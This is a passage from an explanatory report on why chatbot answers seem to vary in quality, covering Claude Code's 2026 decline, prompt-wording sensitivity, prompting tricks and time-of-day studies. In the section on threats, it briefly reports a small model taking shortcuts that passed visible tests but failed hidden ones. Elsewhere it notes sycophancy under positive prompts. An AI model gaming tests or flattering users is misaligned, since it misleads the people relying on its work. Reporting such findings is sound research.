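Users were much less successful at guessing the cause. Much of the speculation in 2026 was that Anthropic had secretly weakened, or "nerfed", Claude to cut costs or free up computing power for Mythos, a larger model it was testing. None of the investigations found this. Anthropic had already issued a general denial in its 2025 postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In April 2026 it again said that it never intentionally degrades its models.

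The suspicion had some basis, since Anthropic had suffered outages and tightened its usage limits at peak hours. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company admitted demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". OpenAI's head of revenue had told staff that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power, though a competitor has an interest in saying so. But a usage limit restricts how many requests a customer can make, and is not evidence of any change in the quality of each answer.

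Saving computing power and improving the product were also harder to separate than either side suggested. All three of the 2026 changes were meant to reduce the number of tokens that Claude processed or wrote. Anthropic's stated reasons were speed, customers' usage limits and excessive length. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that the company had really wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions and that latency was "a convenient excuse". The same change would serve both purposes, so nobody can tell from the code which mattered more. Work on efficiency can also lower quality unintentionally. In 2025, the corrupted output and the dropped token both involved techniques for making the servers faster.

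Anthropic announced the cut in reasoning effort in the tool and in its list of updates, but many people missed the announcement. One programmer on the forum Hacker News learned of the new default only after the quality of the output had dropped sharply, and estimated having lost a day's work to it.

### What critics answered

Many customers objected less to the faults than to how long Anthropic took to admit them. Some told Fortune or wrote online that they felt "gaslit", because the company's early replies had implied that nothing was wrong. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that the silence had encouraged speculation and left users to assume that the problem was their own. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, was glad of the explanation but called a month's wait "crummy". His team had measured a 47 percent fall in the quality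 of Claude's code. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 3 percent, because it combines defects, security problems and task completion, while Anthropic's is the effect of one instruction on one evaluation.

A more serious objection is that the official list of causes may be incomplete. Before the April postmortem, Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, had replied to Laurenzo's analysis. He argued that part of it mistook hidden reasoning for reduced reasoning, because a recent update had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen and from stored transcripts. But he also listed a change that the postmortem leaves out. On February 9, Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each turn.

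In a later reply, Cherny reported on five transcripts from a dissatisfied user. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default didn't explain the problems. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to those turns and suggested switching it off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another said the results were as poor as before, so there is too little evidence to establish adaptive thinking as a fourth cause.

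The dates give it some support. Laurenzo saw Claude's behaviour begin to change in late February, after adaptive thinking had arrived but before any of the three official causes existed. Hidden reasoning can't account for the shift from reading files to editing them, because that shift shows up in the tool calls. But the work itself may have changed over those weeks, since the analysis followed real projects rather than a fixed set of tasks.

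Other users said that Claude Code was handing more tasks than they expected to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. One claimed that the length instruction was still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal, and had written a program to counteract it. This user reported an improvement, which InfoQ took as confirmation that the instruction had done harm. The evidence is weak because the user had no comparison to rule out chance.

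Anthropic did covertly weaken a model two months later, though not to save money. It deliberately made Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, less effective at helping users build highly capable AI, for example at designing the systems used to train it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the methods listed in the system card, the technical document published with the model. They included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings, without notifying the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic soon backed down. The limit depended on the subject of the request and not on how busy the servers were, so it does not contradict the company's denial about demand. But a researcher who suspected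 that Anthropic had secretly weakened Fable 5's help on that subject would have been right.

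## Why do small changes of wording matter, and do popular prompting tricks work?

Users rarely know what a company has changed on its servers, but they can change their own wording, and new wording often produces a different answer. Engineers use the term "prompt sensitivity" for how much the output or score changes when a prompt's wording or layout changes but its meaning does not. So a user who says that a phrase fixed a failing request may well be right. There is much less evidence that the same phrase will help with other requests.

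### How the same request can lead to different answers

"List the payments" and "Please list the payments" mean the same thing, but the software turns them into different sequences of tokens. The model computes its answer from the exact sequence it receives, with no separate step that first reduces both texts to a shared meaning. Even a space at the end of a prompt can change the tokens.

A change of wording, like a rounding error on a server, is most likely to change the answer when two options are nearly tied. But rewording can move the logits much further than rounding does, so it can also change answers that were not as close. For example, if a new wording lowers the logit for "yes" by 0.5 in a yes-or-no question, a 60 percent probability of "yes" drops to 48 percent, and at a temperature of zero the answer changes from yes to no.

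Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined how small open models process the same question written in 12 different templates. Each layer of a model turns the text into a new list of numbers, called a hidden state. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, the hidden states for pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. In Llama 3.2 3B, the hidden states for prompts with the same meaning moved apart, from a distance of almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. Some of that growth may only reflect larger numbers in the later layers.

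They link this distance to the answer with an approximate inequality:

|change in log probability of the answer| ≤ size of gradient × distance between hidden states

The gradient measures how strongly the answer's probability responds to a small change in the hidden state. The inequality sets an upper limit on the change in the answer, so a large distance allows a big change but doesn't require one. The researchers therefore forced the two hidden states to match at one layer, and the model became less sensitive to the wording. This confirms that the distance matters, though one would expect that result from making the two inputs more alike.

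They also found that the template usually affected the logits more than the question did. This makes sense because the template's layout largely determines whether the next token should be a letter, a number or the start of a sentence.

Some layouts and phrases also resemble particular kinds of text from the training data. In Cohen (2024), *To "Howdy," or Not to "Howdy," That Is the Question*, the researcher Abel Salinas points out that people often begin with "hello" or end with "thank you" on forums such as Quora. A model that receives a greeting might therefore answer more like people on those forums. This is speculation, and Salinas's team did not find a full explanation. They found that answers changed more often on items that human annotators had disagreed about, which is what we would expect if near-ties are part of the cause, but the correlation was too weak to account for most of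 the changes.

### The early experiments

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, studied GPT-2 and GPT-3, which people usually prompted with a few worked examples. The researchers gave the models four film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review to label. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. With some orders a model labelled more than 85 percent of the new reviews correctly, and with others about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly every review the same label.

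An order of examples that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order gave 88.7 percent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 percent with the next size down. The largest GPT-3's accuracy hardly varied with order on film reviews (a standard deviation of 0.6 points), but it varied more on telling subjective sentences from objective ones (7.3 points). *Order Matters* (2025) tested newer models and found that the order of examples still mattered and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

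Layout can matter as much as order. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as capital letters, line breaks and whether a colon followed the word "Passage". They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks. Their widely quoted result is a gap of 76 percentage points between two layouts on one task with LLaMA-2-13B, but the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points. Even that figure reflects an unlucky choice more than a typical one, because it compares the extremes of ten layouts, and trying more can only widen the gap.

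Layouts that worked well for one model again did little for others. When one of two LLaMA-2 models scored at least two points higher than the other with one layout, switching to a different layout put it at least two points behind in 14 percent of cases. A company comparing two versions with a single prompt could therefore pick the wrong one.

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested even smaller changes on 11,000 questions from 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm. Adding one space to the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's answers. Its accuracy fell from 78.6 percent to 78.5 percent with the space at the start and 78.4 percent with it at the end.

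Those two findings are consistent. If each of 500 changes is as likely to add a right answer as to remove one, the total typically moves by √500, or about 22 answers, which is 0.2 percentage points. Some of the answers would probably have changed without the space, because ChatGPT does not always give the same answer to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero.

Asking for a particular output format had a larger effect, changing at least 10 percent of the answers. ChatGPT's accuracy was 79.6 percent when the prompt specified no format and 74.4 percent when the prompt required XML, a format for data files.

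### Does the scoring exaggerate the effect?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. One common method for multiple-choice tests checks only which listed option the model rates as most likely, without letting it write a reply. Another searches the reply for an answer in a fixed form. If a new wording leads the model to write "oxygen" when the program is searching for "B", the program marks a correct answer wrong.

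One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings each. With the usual scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a school science test ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the researchers instead had another model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the models also became much steadier. For the four open models, the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that every wording ranks them identically.

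Human markers largely agreed with the judging model, so its marking did not obscure real differences. Scores also varied little with wording on a mathematics test marked by a program that recognised equivalent expressions, rather than by a model.

This objection weakens some of the early results. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by the option it rated most likely, so the 76-point gap may partly reflect the scoring. They also tried a stricter method, which accepted a reply only if it began with the expected answer, and the gaps were wider.

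The objection is weaker for individual questions. Human markers checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and all 12 wordings led to the same mark, right or wrong, for only 73 percent of the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52 percent.

Each rewording changes less than a quarter of the results. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.81 over all six benchmarks. This implies that any two wordings led to different marks on at most about 9 percent of the questions, and about 16 percent on GPQA. Someone comparing average scores can mostly ignore such changes, but they can matter a great deal to someone who needs one particular answer.

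Rigid scoring is also a fair test for users whose software needs the answer in a fixed form. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) found that some apparent failures of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning in mathematics occurred because its output contained no final answer that the scoring program could extract. They still found that changing the prompt style altered the ranking of the seven models they compared.

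The same researchers found that in their own copy of a truthfulness test, option A was the correct answer to all 500 selected questions. Any phrase that made a model more likely to answer A would therefore have seemed to make it more truthful. After they shuffled the options, always answering A would score 23.8 percent.

### Newer models and models with tools

Wording still affects larger models, though generally less. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews studies of political and moral questions and reports that paraphrasing usually affects bigger models less, although all of those in a recent survey experiment were still sensitive to it. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but can still be affected by the phrasing, the requested output format or the tools available.

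Recent experiments have produced very different results, partly because they define "the same meaning" differently. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a test in which models chose which of two problems to deal with first. The researchers discarded any rewording that either of two judges considered unnatural or different in meaning, then gave the remaining 262 prompts to each of four models four times. None of the models showed a reliable shift in its choices.

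*AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how often models go along with an answer that the prompt endorses. On 48 items in Twi, a Ghanaian language, one rewording cut the rate for Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, from 70.8 percent (34 items) to 4.2 percent (two items). The paper describes the new wording only as seemingly related to the old one, so a difference in meaning may explain part of the change.

Running the same prompt several times does not reveal how sensitive a model is to wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested models with two similarly worded prompts asking for the 20 most important genes in a table of gene measurements. Some models returned nearly the same list for both prompts, while others returned lists with almost no genes in common. Yet each prompt could produce very stable lists when repeated. A user who got the same list from one prompt five times would have had good reason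 to trust it, without knowing that the other wording gave a different list.

Many chatbots can now call a calculator, a search engine or another program while they answer, which gives the wording another way to affect the result. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave six open models tools for questions about molecules, networks, music, financial tables and mathematics, and worded the instructions in five ways.

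Researchers used five wordings to ask Qwen3-8B how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) a molecule contains. With four of them, the model called a tool that counts heavy atoms and answered correctly. The fifth wording put the molecule before the question, and the model counted the atoms without the tool and got the wrong answer. When the researchers included the tool's result in the prompt, the model answered correctly with all five wordings, so the wording affected whether it called the tool, not whether it could use the result.

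If c is the share of questions on which the model calls a tool, a₁ its accuracy on those questions and a₀ its accuracy on the rest, then:

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

On the molecule questions, models that called a tool were right at least 97 percent of the time. If a model gets 98 percent right with the tool and 45 percent without it, a wording that raises tool use from 50 to 90 percent of questions lifts its accuracy from about 72 to 93 percent without improving its underlying chemistry ability.

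Tool use fell most when the prompt asked for only the answer. On questions about networks, Llama 3.1 8B called a tool nearly every time with one wording and less than a third of the time with another. Removing the clauses about output format shrank the difference between its highest and lowest calling rates from 69 points to 9. A user who adds "just give me the answer" could likewise get a reply that skips a useful search or calculation. Other models reacted differently, and the five wordings had no consistent order from best to worst.

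Part of the problem was that the researchers had the models request a tool by writing a line of plain text. When they switched three models to their built-in tool-calling formats, all three called a tool for every molecule question with every wording. In mathematics, where a tool supplies only part of the solution, Qwen3-8B still called one on between 24 and 84 percent of questions, depending on the wording.

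Most of these detailed measurements come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters or from commercial models that have since been replaced by stronger ones. They show how wording can affect an answer, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in the best models of late 2026.

### "Please" and "I order you"

Many popular tricks add a phrase that contains no information about the task. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested one such trick, politeness, in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 questions from GPQA, on which people with doctorates in the subject score about 65 percent. One version of the prompt began "Please answer the following question", and another began "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times with each opening.

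The opening could make a large difference on individual questions. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points between the polite and commanding versions of one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. If the opening made no difference and the 100 tries were independent, chance would almost never produce a gap of even 30 points on any of the 198 questions.

However, the tries may not have been fully independent. The team set the temperature to zero, where most variation comes from server conditions, and requests sent at about the same time may share those conditions. Some of the gaps could therefore be due more to the servers than to the phrase.

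Over the whole test, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The number of questions GPT-4o got right on all 100 tries was the same whether the prompt gave an order or asked politely. When a question counted as solved if at least 51 of the 100 answers were right, the two wordings differed by 4 points, which could be due to chance.

GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher with "please" by that looser standard. This was the only significant result among 18 comparisons of the polite, commanding and plain versions. With 18 independent comparisons of equally good prompts, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about 10 percent of the time, so this result is weak evidence that politeness helps.

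Adding a phrase to a prompt can matter a lot for one task even if it matters little on average. Suppose the bookkeeper gives a chatbot five kinds of task and knows the true success rate for each, with and without the phrase.

| Task | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find double payments | 30% | 85% | +55 |
| Add up the bank charges | 80% | 30% | −50 |
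| Sort payments by type | 95% | 94% | −1 |
| Match payments to invoices | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| Flag unusual amounts | 45% | 48% | +3 |
| Average | 62% | 63% | +1 |

If the bookkeeper only looks for double payments, the phrase is well worth using. A colleague who mostly adds up bank charges should avoid it. Either would be giving bad advice if they recommended their own practice to the whole office, even though it suits their own work.

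In practice nobody knows these rates, and a single comparison can mislead. For example, the phrase does slightly more harm than good when the task is matching payments to invoices. The request fails 40 percent of the time without the phrase and succeeds 58 percent of the time with it. Someone who tries once without the phrase and then once with it will therefore see a failure followed by a success 23 percent of the time (0.40 × 0.58), and may conclude that the phrase fixed the problem.

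A real benefit on one request may also be hard to repeat. If the phrase happened to tip a near-tie, it may not help with next month's bank statement, which will contain different text and have near-ties in other places. The Wharton team could establish a phrase's effect on a question only by asking that exact question 200 times.

Removing the instruction on how to phrase the answer did have a consistent effect. It reduced the share of questions answered correctly on all 100 tries by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. By the looser standard of 51 correct answers in 100 tries, neither model's score changed significantly. The instruction seems to have made correct answers more dependable without helping the models solve more questions.

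### Tips, threats and expert personas

The idea of offering a chatbot money spread from a social media post in late 2023. Salinas and Morstatter tested it by ending the prompt with a sentence that either promised a tip for a perfect response or said there would be no tip. They compared ChatGPT with three sizes of Llama 2, two of which appear below.

| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
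|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| No tip | 35.3% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| Tip of 1 dollar | 52.0% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| Tip of 10 dollars | 52.6% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| Tip of 1,000 dollars | 47.8% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

The smallest Llama's accuracy rose by about ten points when the prompt offered a modest tip, far too large a gain to be luck on 11,000 questions. The largest Llama became less accurate with every tip, and the drop grew with the amount. ChatGPT's accuracy hardly changed. A user of the smallest Llama could truthfully have reported that tipping works, but following that advice would have made the largest Llama less accurate.

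The money itself is an unlikely explanation, since a thousand-dollar tip helped the small model less than a one-dollar tip. Any added text, whether it mentions a tip or today's date, changes the tokens the model works from. The added sentence may also have changed how often the small model replied in the format the scoring program could read.

The evidence on threats is thinner. *Under Pressure* (2026) tested a very small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, on four tasks under eight emotional framings, with five runs of each task per framing. The model passed all the visible tests in 9 of 20 runs with a threatening prompt, but in only 1 of 20 with a calm one. Threats had no special advantage, though, because a prompt that appealed to the wish for approval led to 10 passes. With only four tasks, the result may also depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

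In 11 of the 20 runs with the strongest pressure, the model's output contained signs of a shortcut, compared with none when the prompt was calm. Under this pressure, the model passed the visible tests in 8 runs but the hidden tests in only 5, so a user who saw only the visible tests would have overestimated how much the pressure helped.

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel and Liang, 2026) compared prompts that expressed joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity. The positive prompts led to more accurate and less toxic answers, but also to more sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user. People may prefer answers that agree with them, so anyone who judges a trick by how good the answers seem could be misled.

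Prompting guides also often recommend giving the model a role, such as "You are an expert full-stack developer". Researchers at the University of Southern California found that the value of such personas depends on the task, and that they can lower accuracy even where they improve other aspects of a model's behaviour. A persona can change the tone and level of an answer, but it doesn't add facts to the model's weights.

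### Wording that adds information

Some rewording helps because it makes the request clearer. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions ten times, for example in another style, with typing errors or with irrelevant facts added. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with high average scores also had scores that varied less between rewrites, and they tended to contain technical terms and explicit directions.

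Part of that pattern probably comes from the scale, because marks that average 98 out of 100 have little room to vary. So the team also tested the idea directly, by using a program to add precise terms and directions to other prompts. In programming tasks, this reduced the spread in marks by 40.7 percent without lowering the average.

One of the paper's examples replaces "Check the inputs" with "Validate function parameters". The first could mean checking the type of data or checking whether the values make sense, and the second removes some of that ambiguity. The change is better described as a clearer request than as a trick, and it would also help a human programmer.

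Explaining the situation can also work better than telling a model to think harder. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, play students who rank schools in order of preference. Under this procedure, an honest ranking is always the best strategy, because a rejected application moves on to the student's next choice. When the prompt stated that fact, the average error in the models' rankings fell from 4.2 to 0.2 percent.

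Prompts that asked the models to plan through the rounds, or to consider what the other students might believe, made their choices worse overall. The extra reasoning may have led the models to try clever strategies when the simple one was best.

The researchers deliberately chose models that made enough mistakes to leave room for improvement. More capable models already played close to the best strategy, so prompts could do little to improve their play. The same limit applies to any prompting trick, so advice that was sound for a model in 2024 may do nothing for its successors.

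### A strange trick that worked

In tests by Leviathan and colleagues, pasting the whole prompt in twice clearly helped models that did not reason first, though the trick sounds no more sensible than offering a tip. The gains were most striking on a task designed for the tests, in which the model must give the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.3 percent of these right with one copy of the prompt and 97.3 percent with two.

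With one copy, the model processes all the names before it reaches the question. A second copy lets it process the names again with the question already in its context. If this theory is right, repetition should help more when a multiple-choice test puts the answer options before the question than after it, and it did.

A related experiment also fits the theory. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, not the accompanying passage, and accuracy did not change. With only one copy of the passage, the model can't process it a second time. So two users who both say they "repeat the prompt" may be doing different things, only one of which helps.

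The theory also explains why the benefit mostly disappears in models that reason before they answer. These models often begin by restating the request, which already gives them a second copy. Many current models reason by default, so the trick is now most useful for quick replies with reasoning turned off.

The blog post *Some thoughts on LLM coding* uses prompt repetition as an example of research that "looks indistinguishable from superstitious nonsense at first glance", and advises readers to distrust prompting tips that have no published tests behind them. That is a sensible default, although an untested tip may still work. How reasonable a tip sounds is a poor guide to whether it works. Pasting in a prompt twice raised accuracy in dozens of comparisons, even though it seems silly. In the school-ranking experiment, a model told to plan ahead made worse choices, although the advice seems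 wise.

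## Does the time of day or year change how well a model answers?

Several researchers have looked for an effect of the time of day or year on how well a model answers, but so far nobody has convincingly shown that one exists. A model's weights don't change with the clock, so any effect would have to come from the servers, a date in the prompt or the user. After a poor answer, it may still seem sensible to save difficult requests for early morning if fewer people use the service then.

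### The winter-break theory

In late November 2023, ChatGPT users began to complain that GPT-4 had become lazy. In *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, Jeffrey describes a user who asked for a data file with many product entries. ChatGPT filled in one entry as a template and told the user to add the rest.

OpenAI replied on December 8 that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the change was not intentional. According to CIO Dive, the company also said that training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in writing style and refusal behavior. Such differences may affect only some prompts, which makes them hard to detect. The complaints began about two weeks after the November update, which could have caused them if users took that long to notice.

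Science Times (2023) reports that a user named Mike Swoopskee suggested the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year. The theory soon spread, and there is a way it could be true. A language model has no clock, but a system prompt can give it the date, and the model writes text that fits what came before. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist who had helped measure GPT-4's changes between March and June 2023, told CIO Dive that December texts in the training data might be less detailed than those from May.

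Others suspected a financial motive. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* pointed out that shorter answers save OpenAI money, and cited an estimate that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run. Saving money is a possible motive, but it is not evidence that OpenAI shortened the answers.

Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested the seasonal theory on December 11. Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 954 times, half with a system prompt that set the date in May and half with one that set it in December. The answers averaged 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December one, a difference of about 5 percent. By Lynch's calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in ten million tries.

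The next day, the researcher Ian Arawjo reported that he could not reproduce the effect with 240 answers. He also objected to Lynch's t-test, because this statistical test assumes that the data follow a bell curve and the answer lengths did not. Arawjo found no significant difference with a test better suited to such data, according to *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023).

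The objection to the t-test is fairly weak, because averages of 477 answers follow a bell curve closely even when the individual lengths don't. Arawjo's failure to find the effect is a stronger objection. Lynch's figures imply that the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If Arawjo's 240 answers were split evenly between the months, an effect as large as Lynch's would have been significant about three times in four. With 240 answers for each month, it would have been significant about 19 times in 20. Jeffrey writes that someone else reproduced Lynch's result, but does not name them.

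Zaharia thought the difference was small enough to be due to chance. That is hard to accept if Lynch's 954 answers were independent, but they may not have been. Lynch did not say whether the May and December requests alternated. If all the May requests were sent first, any change on OpenAI's servers before the December ones would have looked like an effect of the date.

Lynch's test also compared only two months. Small changes to a prompt can alter the answer for no obvious reason, so a gap between "May" and "December" may have nothing to do with winter. Evidence for the theory would have to show that December differs from every other month, not just May. The complaints were also about ChatGPT leaving work undone, but a program that is 5 percent shorter may be just as good.

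OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo on January 25, 2024. Its announcement, *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), describes the new version as more thorough at tasks such as writing code and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". So the company treated the laziness as a fault in the earlier version, though the announcement doesn't explain what caused it. Any improvement users noticed afterwards could not show whether the time of year had been the cause, because December had also ended by then.

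### One physics question, every three hours

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) ran the most detailed study of time effects, *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They gave a single snapshot of GPT-4o the same German Physics Olympiad question ten times every three hours, from August 5 to October 31, 2025. They kept the prompt and settings constant, with the temperature at 1.

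The model had to decide which of four statements about two batteries and two light bulbs were correct. Only one was. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly, so scores ran from 0 to 1. The average over 6,930 answers was 0.632, and it did not drift significantly over the three months.

The researchers averaged each group of ten answers and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. Six waves were statistically significant, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together, they accounted for 20.3 percent of the variance in the averages. When the waves reinforced one another most strongly, they moved the score by 0.139 from its lowest point to its highest. Tschisgale and Wulff concluded that the model's performance followed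 a daily rhythm that changed over the week.

The paper's own figures allow a check that it does not include. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260. If the ten answers in each group were independent and nothing changed over time, the variance of the averages would be:

0.260² / 10 ≈ 0.0068

The actual variance can be worked out from the strengths of the six waves, which add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3 percent of the total, the total is:

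0.00139 / 0.203 ≈ 0.0069

Chance can therefore explain almost all of the variation. A real rhythm of the reported size would have added to the chance variation and raised the total variance to about 0.0080. A variance estimated from around 700 averages is typically off by about 5 percent, so the data fit chance alone well and a rhythm of that size badly.

Six waves could still pass the significance test by chance, because the researchers tested about 88 frequencies. Each had a 5 percent chance of passing in data with no rhythm, so about four should have passed by luck. If the tests were independent, six or more would pass a little over a quarter of the time.

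The 20 percent figure is also weaker evidence of a cycle than it looks, because it adds up only the waves that turned out to be strong. With the paper's settings, pure noise would typically produce a "periodic" share of roughly 15 percent.

The simplest daily rhythm would produce a 24-hour wave, but none stood out. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that a daily pattern that varies over the week should instead produce waves of about 28 and 21 hours. The observed 21.0-hour wave fits this exactly, but the 30.9-hour wave fits less well.

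They link the 9.6-hour wave to a 12-hour rhythm that varies over the week in the same way, and give its expected periods as 10.6 and 9.2 hours. Their own formula gives about 12.9 and 11.2 hours, so the 9.6-hour wave does not fit. If the formula may include any number of such combinations, it allows a wave at every whole number of cycles per week, so almost any peak will be close to one.

There could still be a small effect, with real variation over time having a standard deviation of up to about 3 points on a 100-point scale. A smooth 24-hour wave would have to be smaller than that, or it would have been clear in the data. Even if all six waves were real, they would account for only about 2 percent of the variance among single answers, so a person who asked the question once could not notice them.

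It would also be unclear how far the result applied to other questions. The researchers chose this one because GPT-4o's success rate on it was not close to 0% or 100%. Small changes are easier to detect on such a question, but a change on one question doesn't necessarily mean that the whole service is getting better or worse.

Nobody seems to have published a reply or replication. The data are public, though, so anyone could look for strong waves in the first half of the record and check whether they also appear in the second half.

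### Other tests of hours and days

A much larger set of answers shows no effect of the day. In *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, Bashah, Huixin and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, about medical emergencies at the dentist. They repeated the same questions in three languages on each of the first seven days of March 2026 and collected 27,300 answers. Daily accuracy stayed between 92.7 and 93.2 percent.

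March 1 was a Sunday, so the study included two weekend days. The combined daily totals give an accuracy of 93.0 percent for both the weekend and weekdays. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference is about 0.7 points either side of zero. The team compared days, not hours, so they could have missed a regular pattern within each day.

Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, also found stable performance. They had GPT-4.1 write programs to search simulated collider data for signs of a new particle, and repeated the test over five days that included a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, probably because fewer people were using the service, but the average quality of its analyses hardly changed. They probably did only 16 runs a day, however, so they would have missed anything but a large difference in quality.

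Kilimci, Başer Can and Tanalp (2026), in *Evaluation of the accuracy, consistency, and scientific reliability of AI-powered Chatbots*, asked two versions of ChatGPT 25 yes-or-no questions about root-canal treatment in the morning, afternoon and evening. ChatGPT-3.5 was right 81.4 percent of the time in the morning, 88.9 percent in the afternoon and 82.2 percent in the evening. The figures for GPT-4o were 83.0, 83.3 and 85.4 percent.

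The significance tests published with those figures compare the two versions at each time of day, not the times with each other. But each percentage comes from fewer than 50 answers, and the largest gap, 7.5 points, is about one standard error. The researchers also caution that local time in Turkey is a poor guide to how busy a global service is.

One study found a significant difference between times of day in the consistency of chatbots' answers, but not in their accuracy. In *Information Quality and Semantic Stability of AI Chatbot Responses*, Coşkun, Karaman and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots 22 questions about dentures in morning, afternoon and evening sessions on three days. They used software to measure how similar in meaning the repeated answers were, with identical answers scoring 1. The average was 0.863 for morning sessions, 0.874 for afternoon and 0.841 for evening.

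The researchers attribute this to ordinary variation between runs. Three days provide only three pairs of evening sessions to compare, and one unusual evening would affect two of them. Answers can also differ in meaning without being worse.

According to VibeCodeHQ, Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code in spring 2026 also estimated that Claude reasoned least at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, when American internet use is high. She took this as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to demand. But OpenClawEco reports that, in the same analysis, Claude reasoned less overall outside peak hours, which doesn't fit that explanation.

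The differences between hours were small until March, when Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from users. Laurenzo then had to estimate the reasoning's length indirectly, so some of the new variation may have come from her estimates. If she compared all 24 hours, two could also look unusually bad by chance.

### What could cause a real effect

Tschisgale and Wulff cite research showing that demand for chatbots peaks in working hours and on weekdays. When a service is busy, its operator can keep answers fast by shortening long prompts, restricting the tokens the model may choose from, or sending some requests to a compressed copy of the model that stores its weights less precisely. Any of these could make answers worse. These techniques are known, but a particular company may not use them at busy times, and Anthropic has denied reducing quality because of demand or the time of day.

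Quality could also vary with the time of day without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that some of its older machines gave slightly worse results for Codex. If a company used such machines mainly at busy hours, average quality would fall when demand rose. A routing fault could also cause variation, since the share of requests it misdirects may change from hour to hour. Larger batches at busy times change the rounding in the model's calculations and therefore some answers, but there is no evidence that this lowers average quality.

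Large companies serve users in many time zones, which would weaken a daily pattern because evening in Europe is the middle of the working day in America. They can also weaken it by moving requests between data centres and switching on more machines when demand rises.

Some apparent time effects may come from the user. If the bookkeeper does routine work in the morning and leaves the most confusing accounts until the evening, the chatbot will seem to get worse every evening even if it hasn't changed. A tired person may also write vaguer requests or have less patience with a mediocre answer. And while Claude Code had its bug with idle sessions, anyone who left a session open overnight would have found it forgetful every morning because it had been idle for hours.

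### An experiment that could settle it

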